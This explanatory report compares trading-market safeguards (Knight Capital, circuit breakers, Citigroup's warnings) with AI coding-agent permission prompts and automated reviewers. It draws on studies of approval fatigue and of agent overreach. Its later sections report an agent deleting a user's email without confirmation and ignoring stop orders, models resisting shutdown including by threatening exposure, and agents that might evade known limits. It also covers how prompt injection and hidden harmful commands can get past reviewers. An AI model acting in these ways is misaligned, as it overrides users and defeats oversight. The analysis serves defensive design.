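$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

A stop at the limit would have triggered within about a second. That limit might have interrupted ordinary trading, but one a hundred times higher would still have triggered in about 80 seconds. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies.

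Stopping did not undo the damage. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The loss came from these positions. The trading also helped some other investors and hurt others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

### What regulators require of trading firms

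Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that are erroneous or would exceed preset financial limits. At least once a year, each broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

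On paper, this is stricter than a requirement to have a switch, but at Knight it became close to one. In its first review, the firm mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if the order-splitting software malfunctioned. Employees later disagreed about whether some procedures required an evaluation of controls or "merely an identification that controls and procedures existed". The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

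Knight also responded too narrowly to an earlier failure. In October 2011, one of its trading desks quoted prices using leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. That is less than 3% of what the accident cost, so the fine can't have given firms much more reason to be careful. The settlement also required an outside consultant to review Knight's controls, which comes closer to assurance than the chief executive's signature did. One failure doesn't prove the rule useless, because nobody can count the bad orders that other brokers' controls blocked.

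The EU explicitly requires firms that trade by algorithm to have an override. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, firms must also establish how they will develop and test it. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, keeps this testing provision in its handbook.

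Firms must also assess themselves every year and test whether their systems and controls, including the kill function, hold up under stress. Senior managers must approve the resulting report, any internal auditors must check it, and the firm must fix the deficiencies it finds. This goes further than the AI Kill Switch Act, whose text requires no test before an emergency, but the firm still assesses itself, as Knight did.

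Article 12 alone would have been of limited use to Knight. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse trades that have gone through, and a faulty program can send new orders as fast as the firm cancels the old ones, so the firm also has to cut off the program.

### Why a halt can attract the fall it is meant to stop

In a market-wide halt, unlike in Knight's case, there may be nothing to repair. Share prices can fall because traders are panicking or because the companies are worth less. A halt might calm a panic, but if the companies are worth less, prices still have to fall when trading resumes.

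The prospect of a trading halt can even cause prices to fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this "magnet effect", in which prices drop faster as they approach the level that triggers a halt. Investors cannot sell their shares during a halt, whatever news arrives. That makes the shares riskier to own, so some investors sell beforehand, and the price has to drop far enough to attract buyers willing to take the risk.

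Suppose a share would trade at $100 if no halt were possible, but at $97 if everyone knew that trading was about to stop. While investors think a halt is 10% likely, they will pay about

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $97 = $99.70

If the chance rises to 50%, the price falls to $98.50. Each fall brings the market closer to the trigger, which makes a halt more likely and lowers the price again, even though nobody is panicking or has learned anything bad about the company.

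Chen and colleagues compared the model with trading from 2013 to 2020 in S&P 500 futures, which closely follow the index. As the market neared a trigger, prices became more volatile, large falls became more likely and trading increased. Volatility also rose faster near the trigger, as the model predicts. Bad news lowers prices and makes them more volatile, so some of this pattern might appear even without circuit breakers.

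*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that were approaching their own upper price limits during a market collapse. The pull of those limits grew sixfold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. But *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found that results conflict and are hard to generalise from one market to another.

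### China in 2016 and New York in 1997

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices in 2015. Its first trigger was at 5%, and its second, at 7%, closed the market for the day. The breaker halted trading on January 4 and January 7, two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, made prices slower to reflect the news, and contributed to volatility and speculation. Chinese share prices normally vary more than American ones. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Hui Chen's advice that a market this volatile needs a wider threshold, because a tight one interrupts normal trading and sets off the magnet effect more often.

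The United States had made a similar mistake. After share prices fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987, exchanges agreed to halt trading if the Dow Jones index fell by a fixed number of points. The first trigger was 250 points, which was a 12% fall at the time. The exchanges later raised it to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that by October 27, 1997, this was only a 4.5% fall. Trading stopped for half an hour at 2:36 p.m. that day. After it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second trigger, which closed the market for the day.

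The first trigger was too sensitive. The index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and SEC staff saw little sign in 1997 that buyers had run out. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by US exchanges and trading firms, people in the industry also thought the second trigger may have encouraged selling because it was so close to the first and could end trading for the day. China's two triggers were just as close together.

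US exchanges switched to percentage triggers of 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. These proved too loose in the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without a halt. The current levels date from 2012.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current circuit breaker had its first real use when Covid-19 reached the United States. It halted trading four times in ten days:

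| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The index went lower after every halt, so none of them prevented the day's losses. The MWCB Working Group nevertheless concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Prices moved less from second to second once trading resumed, and shares of every company in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

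The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index fell 6.1% on March 11 without reaching 7%, and 12.2% on March 16 without reaching 13%. A separate study by the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders held back just before the halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to trade.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because traders had a couple of hours to watch the trigger approach on only one of the four days, March 18. On March 9, 12 and 16, the index hit the trigger within six minutes of the opening, after futures had already fallen by the maximum 5% allowed overnight. On March 16 it took one second, and most companies in the index had not begun trading on their main exchange. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, which has never halted trading. Investors would have the strongest reason to sell as that level approached,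 because they could be locked in overnight.

The calm after the halts is also hard to interpret. Prices usually move most in the first minutes of the day, so a market halted at 9:35 might have been calmer by 9:50 anyway. Both studies came from bodies that represent or include the exchanges that run the halts. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts on those four days and thought the market would probably have been fine without them, though this can't be tested.

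The mechanism worked well, and trading in all of the more than 9,000 share listings stopped in time. However, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures stopped trading by hand, when its staff heard about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during that time.

Four successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the mechanism works at least 47% of the time. Drills add much more evidence. The companies that distribute US market data test the circuit breaker four times a year, and each exchange must take part at least twice. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges found they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% halt. They agreed on a common procedure and tested it in September 2020. The working group then recommended that every exchange require its most important member firms to join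 a drill each year and confirm that they can receive the halt and restart messages.

### August 24, 2015

Price bands for single shares were a response to the 2010 flash crash, when some shares briefly traded for as little as a penny. The bands prevent trades at such prices, but they can still cause trouble elsewhere, as they did on August 24, 2015, when worries before the opening had already pushed prices down sharply.

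There were 1,278 single-security halts on August 24, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings, because professional traders buy the fund when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. To do this, they need to know what the holdings are worth. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, made this point in a speech covered by Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016). On August 24, many shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. Five minutes into the day, the exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. Traders had to guess what many funds were worth, and some fund prices collapsed.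 Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund whose Nasdaq holdings had opened on time also fell much further than they did.

The way trading restarted made the disruption worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, reopened each one with an auction and limited how far the auction price could be from the last price before the halt. If a fund had crashed to $70 while its holdings were worth $95, the auction might not be able to reach $95. The fund would then reopen too low, rise quickly and hit its upper band, which halted it again. SEC staff found that the narrow limits slowed the recovery and may have caused more halts, according to FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The exchange agreed in a Federal Register notice (2015) that the limits had been too narrow.

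Trading in one fund was halted 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Another fund, which tracked the S&P 500, was halted twice. Between those two halts, the gap between the best prices to buy and sell it grew to more than 250 times its average. The most heavily traded fund tracking the same index was never halted, and its gap was only about six times its usual size. The analysis was exploratory and could not determine whether the halts drove traders away or a lack of traders caused the halts.

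Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker was working but did not trigger, because the index it relied on lagged behind the market. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the SEC staff's summary, explains that the official index used Friday's closing prices for New York shares that had not yet opened. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the main fund tracking it was down 7.8%.

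### Repairing the restart

The fund industry's trade body, ICI, argued that the bands had halted trading properly on August 24 and that the uncoordinated reopening was to blame. Regulators largely accepted this. Until then, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not reopened it. The Federal Register's *Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2017) normally requires them to wait for the main exchange's auction and for new price bands. If that exchange has a technical failure, the others can resume trading with the last band as a guide. The exchanges also began to extend an auction when it doesn't produce a price within its limits, and to widen the limits with each extension.

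In March 2020, exchange-traded products whose auctions had this gradual widening were less likely to halt again within half an hour than those whose auctions lacked it. This is what the redesign was meant to achieve, but the two groups traded on different exchanges, so other differences could have contributed.

The bands have better evidence behind them than the market-wide breaker because they are triggered so often. They ran as a trial from April 2013, and exchanges collected data and changed the rules repeatedly before the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent. More than 90% of the time, a share price that reaches its band moves away within five seconds, without a halt. SEC economists found that, by some methods, the bands reduced extreme short-lived price swings compared with an earlier system that only paused trading.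 Another study found that halts and cancelled trades had increased among less heavily traded shares, though it covered a period before one of the main fixes to the rules.

The SEC acknowledged that bands can be too wide to stop bad trades or too narrow to let prices reflect real news. The exchanges have to publish statistics every quarter and an assessment every year. None of the AI override bills described earlier requires comparable reporting.

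### What carries over to AI agents

Automatic triggers are the easiest part of the trading rules to copy. Software outside an agent can count its deletions, payments or messages and cut it off when it exceeds a limit, much as a working limit on Knight's account would have done. But such limits detect only unusual amounts, so they miss mistakes that involve normal ones. An agent that emails one confidential file to the wrong person stays far below any sensible limit, and so does one that sells a few items below cost every day.

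The right limit also has to come from experience. US exchanges have revised the market-wide triggers several times since 1988, and triggers set at a fixed number of points became too strict because share prices rose. A company can learn faster about its agents, which may take thousands of actions a day. But a limit of 50 deletions an hour that suits this year's agent may constantly interrupt a faster one, and users who are tired of interruptions may switch the limit off.

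Traders rush to sell before a halt because they know what triggers it and would lose something if it caught them. An agent under pressure to finish a task might respond similarly to a known limit, for instance by doing the riskiest steps first or dividing them among helper programs. Trading studies can't show how often agents would do this, but companies could look for it by comparing how agents behave near a limit and far from it.

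The biggest difference between pausing an exchange and stopping an agent is that the agent may leave a task half-finished. When an exchange pauses, people are harmed because they cannot sell, but they still own what they owned before. If someone stops an agent after it has changed a company's database password but before it has updated the shop's website with the new one, the website can no longer take orders. Knight's case is closer to this than a paused exchange is, because somebody still had to deal with the unwanted shares after the trading stopped.

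Developers can reduce the problem by dividing the work into steps that are each safe to stop after, or by recording enough to undo an unfinished step. An ordinary halt would then let the agent's software complete or reverse the current step, while an emergency halt would stop everything immediately. The ordinary halt needs a time limit, or a runaway agent could avoid stopping by never finishing its step.

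Restarting the agent needs the same care. While it was stopped, a colleague may have fixed the website by hand, and an agent that carries on with its old plan could break it again. The agent should check the current state of the databases and website before it continues, just as a share now needs a fresh auction price before trading resumes. Other agents that depend on its work may have to wait too. Otherwise they will be working from outdated figures, as the fund traders were on August 24.

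## Do people refuse dangerous actions when agents ask permission?

An approval step can catch mistakes that a limit on an agent's activity would miss, such as emailing one confidential file to the wrong person. But the person asked has to notice the problem and refuse. The best evidence on how often people do comes from coding agents, whose users answer dozens of permission prompts a day.

### Who checks an agent's commands

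A coding agent does much of its work through shell commands, lines of text that make a computer copy a file, install a program or delete a database. Developers have five main ways to decide which commands may run:

| Design | What happens to a command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | It waits until the user agrees | The user may stop reading |
| Allow list | It runs if it matches a rule the user has accepted | A broad rule lets through almost anything |
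| Isolated environment | It runs, but can reach only certain files and websites | Much useful work needs wider access |
| Automated review | Another AI model allows or blocks it | The model may misjudge it |
| No checks | It runs | Nothing catches a mistake |

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program without asking, which is nearly as broad as allowing everything, since a Python program can also delete files.

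Isolation limits the damage a command can do, whether or not the command is safe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's isolated mode, which lets commands write only to the folder where the user started the agent and its subfolders. A mistaken deletion can still destroy the project, but not the rest of the disk. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the drawbacks are that users have to configure each new capability and that any task that needs the wider network breaks the isolation.

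Anthropic calls its automated review "auto mode". Actions that only read files run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, because programmers can normally restore earlier versions. A second AI model reviews nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for a bad command. The reviewer first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flags. If the reviewer blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

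On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Later versions use it by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic has therefore replaced the human approver with a model in most new sessions. It justified the change mainly with an experiment.

### One planted command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

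The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The probability of failure on demand was therefore about 0.86 for the testers and 0.11 for auto mode. The testers' figure is more than eight times the 0.1 that process plants typically assume for a person, and auto mode's is close to it.

The testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

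With this many testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. It matters more whether the testers behaved like people at work. They were paid to finish a task and had no code of their own to lose, so a programmer responsible for a company's only customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was watching, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

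Anthropic sells auto mode and benefits if customers trust it with longer jobs. Its article omits how many different dangerous commands the vendor used, which matters because a reviewer that recognises one deletion command will probably recognise 50 slight variations. It also omits how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands during the study. In an earlier test, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that is about four false alarms for each danger it blocks. After a false alarm, the agent usually just has to try again, which is much less disruptive than interrupting a person.

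### What a person adds to the reviewer

Many companies would like to have both a person and an automated reviewer. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
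| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding a person would have stopped about half a percentage point more.

The testers and auto mode also tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 (13.6%). Some commands were presumably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous.

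A regulator who counted the person as a separate layer of protection and assumed the usual tenfold reduction would expect the 116 missed commands to fall to about 12. In fact 110 would remain, a reduction of about 5%.

Even that may be too optimistic, because the testers and auto mode judged the commands separately. A user who knows that software has already approved a command has one more reason not to read it.

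### When the requests are few and plainly worded

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

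That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and differences between the two studies may explain the gap. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study went too far, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and they finished before they had time to get tired. The prompts also said in ordinary words what would happen, whereas a shell command can be hard for even a programmer to read.

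The two studies also measured different things. Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, and 88% of these participants approved it. They blocked about 68% of the other overreach. So people do refuse agents under favourable conditions.

A popular remedy is to let software approve harmless requests and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Yan tested this with another group, using a model that allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, no better than those who reviewed all 18. A session of 18 actions is too short to show whether filtering helps someone who would otherwise face hundreds of prompts. But the result shows that people may approve an overreaching request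 even after software has correctly flagged it.

A third group set rules beforehand of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the request arrived. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan assigned some of its members separately to even out the group sizes, so the comparison isn't fully random. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company can't judge whether an approval step works by how in control its customers feel.

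### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests. Users could approve that many and still be reading them, since a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous.

A more telling figure is the 39% of plans that the same product's users reject when it asks for approval. They evidently read some requests. Plans arrive less often than other requests, describe the work in sentences and concern something the user cares about. But most people who reject a plan probably want a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a danger in it.

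Users start a quarter of interactive sessions with the permission checks bypassed. If people refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands when asked, and dangerous commands are spread evenly across these sessions, people will stop only about 10% of them overall.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information. A user asked to approve a routine-looking setup script can't tell from its name whether it will delete anything. Fewer prompts might help with fatigue, but they wouldn't make each prompt more informative. Because the reports cover only cases where damage occurred, they can't show how often careful approval prevented it.

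Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A developer may check every line of a new program and not notice that the agent read a password file while writing it, because reading the file leaves no trace in the code.

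Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because people who use agents heavily both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Whatever the reason, awareness doesn't reliably make people careful. When the researchers asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers involved limits, visibility or a way to undo the agent's actions.

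Experienced users may be relying less on approving actions in advance and more on stopping the agent when something looks wrong. Usage records that Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite show that experienced Claude Code users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting could work when the agent spends a long time on mistaken programming, but not when a deletion takes a tenth of a second.

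### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Of these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

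This evidence is more relevant than the experiment because it measures harm instead of clicks, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live systems and checks each action by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more risky work and will look more dangerous even if checking reduces harm.

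The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Anthropic would need to publish the number of sessions of each kind to rule this out.

Some of the harm in the 6.3% may also have come from commands that no one was asked to approve, because manual mode applies broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python program, that auto mode sets aside. The comparison therefore shows how the two products perform as people use them, which is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't measure how well people review the commands they see.

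### Harder tests of the automated reviewer

No independent team appears to have repeated the planted-command experiment, but outside researchers have tested auto mode and found it much weaker on harder cases.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the extent of the permission was not, such as a request to clean up old files without saying which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because more than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which it doesn't review. Even among the actions it reviewed, it let through 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

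Anthropic had earlier reported a miss rate of 17%, based on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their deliberately difficult tasks and say the two results don't contradict each other. They also tested the version available in April, which Anthropic has since strengthened. Still, the 89% from the planted-command study applies to clearly dangerous commands and is unlikely to hold for ambiguous ones.

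People may be most useful when a request is ambiguous. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who typed "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) knows whether that included overwriting the project's history, while the reviewer has to guess. Nobody seems to have compared people with auto mode on the same ambiguous requests, which would be more informative than another study with obvious dangers.

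Another difficulty is that a command's text may not reveal its effect. The command "make clean" normally deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but instructions in a separate file determine what it deletes. In one example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), those instructions also delete the program's source code and its history. Neither a person nor an automated reviewer can tell the two cases apart by reading only the command.

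Wu, Chen and colleagues ran agents on 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way. The harm happened in 62.7% of them with auto mode and in 71.6% when nothing checked the commands. On 682 other risky tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. They ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model and used another company's agent, so these aren't the failure rates of Anthropic's product. The unchecked agents also ran in different software, which could account for some of the difference.

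The paper's own system runs each command in a sealed-off environment, lists what changed, and asks a model whether the user's task called for those changes. If the answer is no, the system restores the earlier state. This cut the harm in the hidden cases to 7.8% and blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the list of changes, the same model blocked 62% of the harmless tasks. The system can't undo an email or a payment, so the sealed-off environment has to cut off the network and record the attempt instead.

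Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an agent will follow them, which is known as prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed. Nearly all of the protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves, so the test provides little evidence about how well the reviewer stops such attacks.

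The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval prompts don't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) points to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch ordinary-looking files before running tests. Fetching them runs a program that steals data, and it is hard to see how a reviewer would know this. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which protects the user even when every reviewer is fooled.

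### Citigroup's 711 warnings

People outside programming and AI also click through warnings. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares, but typed the amount into the field for the number of units instead of their value and created an order for $444 billion.

The trader got a pop-up with 711 warnings but could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Of the warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the bank's other British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without having to read them.

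The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader then got a second pop-up showing the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and clicked "OK". This prompt was short and included the key figure, so too many lines can't explain the second mistake, but a habit of confirming trades might.

Further automatic controls blocked another $7 billion and suspended orders worth $163 billion. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. It lost $48 million. Adding up the regulators' figures shows what each safeguard contributed:

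| Safeguard | Amount stopped |
|---|---|
| Warnings the trader could override | Nothing |
| Automatic blocks and suspensions | About $418 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | About $25 billion |

The trader who approved the order twice also cancelled it, before either monitoring team raised the alarm. One team failed to pass on 284 alerts. The other team's software had filtered out most of the alerts the team should have seen, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader approved the mistaken order when asked but recognised the mistake once something had visibly gone wrong, so software did not simply outperform people in this case.

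The regulators didn't excuse the bank because the trader had clicked through the warning. They fined it about £62 million in total. The FCA called the pop-up "poorly designed", and the PRA noted that traders could click through it "with ease". Both faulted the bank for having no hard limit on the value of a whole order, though its New York desk had had one since 2013. One accident can't show how often pop-ups fail, but these regulators judged the warning by how well it worked rather than by whether the bank had one.

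### Making a warning harder to ignore

Web browsers also warn people before they do something risky, such as opening a site that may steal their password. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these and other security warnings, which has found that people respond differently depending on how a warning is presented and pay less attention as warnings are repeated. Designers can therefore get more people to heed a warning, but only if they don't show it too often.

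Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer agents' requests. They recommend that prompts make clear what an action would change and whether the user could undo it. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. Users should also be able to refuse one command without rejecting the whole approach, or reject the approach without ruling out the command.

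For the "make clean" command, a better prompt would say that it will delete the source code and its history, and that nobody can restore them. Software like that of Wu, Chen and colleagues could supply this information by first running the command in a copy. They have shown that a model makes better decisions with the information, but have not yet shown that people do. Commercial agents also need to improve. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

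Some actions shouldn't be possible to approve with a click, as Citigroup's missing limit shows. Auto mode is meant never to approve sending a company's secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That takes more thought than clicking "OK", and it doesn't interrupt anyone else.

### Can software satisfy a duty of human oversight?

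Suppose a university uses an agent to reject applicants, and an admissions officer has to approve each rejection. The vendor offers to replace those approvals with an automated reviewer. If the results resembled Anthropic's, the reviewer would stop 89% of the clearly wrong rejections, compared with 14% for the officer. But Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee such a system, so the automated reviewer would not count as that oversight.

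Whether software can review an agent's actions in place of a person depends on what the law requires the person to do. If the law requires someone's consent or verification, as Article 14 does when police act on a biometric match, an automated reviewer can't comply, however accurate it is. For most high-risk systems, though, the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. A vendor could argue that software may review each action as long as a person sets the limits, sees what the agent has done and can halt or reverse it. No court has tested that argument, because the duty doesn't apply yet.

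Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe human authority over agents in a similar way. A person should be able to hand over a limited task, see what the agent did, step in while it is working and contest the result. All of this is possible when checks on individual actions are automated. But the person needs a record they can understand and enough time to use it, which a vendor does not provide by merely removing the prompts.

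The university could use the reviewer and keep the officer's click as well. In Anthropic's study, the click added about half a percentage point. But prompts also lead people to switch off the checks. If the extra click led users to bypass all checks in 1% of sessions, the system would lose about 0.9 percentage points, more than the click added. A law requiring the click could therefore make the system slightly less safe.

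There are still good reasons for people to review some actions themselves. A flaw in an automated reviewer affects every customer at once, and an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly, whereas thousands of inattentive users make different mistakes. The same company often supplies both the agent and the reviewer, and can change either overnight. An applicant may also be owed a decision that a person can explain and answer for, even if software makes fewer errors. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

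A regulator could therefore give automated review safety credit on the same terms as any other safeguard, once outsiders have tested it on ambiguous and hidden dangers as well as obvious ones. People could then be responsible mainly for agreeing the plan, setting limits, approving the few irreversible actions, and stopping the agent. They would need testing on these tasks too, since nobody has yet shown that people do them well.

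Manual approval also raises a legal problem. Mitchell and colleagues observe that rules on oversight barely address whether overseers can realistically meet them at each decision. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a vendor whose customers approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands would struggle to show that theirs is, even though a person approved every command that ran.

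## Can a stop order reach a running AI agent?

Someone who has let a bad action through can still try to stop the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, had an agent called OpenClaw sort her overfull email inbox. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue had told it to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages without asking. She repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, the agent did not stop, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it to end the program.

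Until Yue reached that computer, all her overrides were messages to the agent. The approval step, "Confirm before acting", existed only in the agent's instructions, and the agent lost it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue blamed compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a long session so that the model can still read it. She had first tried the agent on a practice inbox, where it behaved well, but that inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so the trial could not have exposed the fault.

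A typed "stop" works only if the model obeys it, whereas ending the program works whatever the model does. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, including one that threatened to expose a user's emails. A stop should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. An assessor looking for the stop button described in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act could easily mistake a chat box that accepts the word "stop" for one.

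### Where a switch can act

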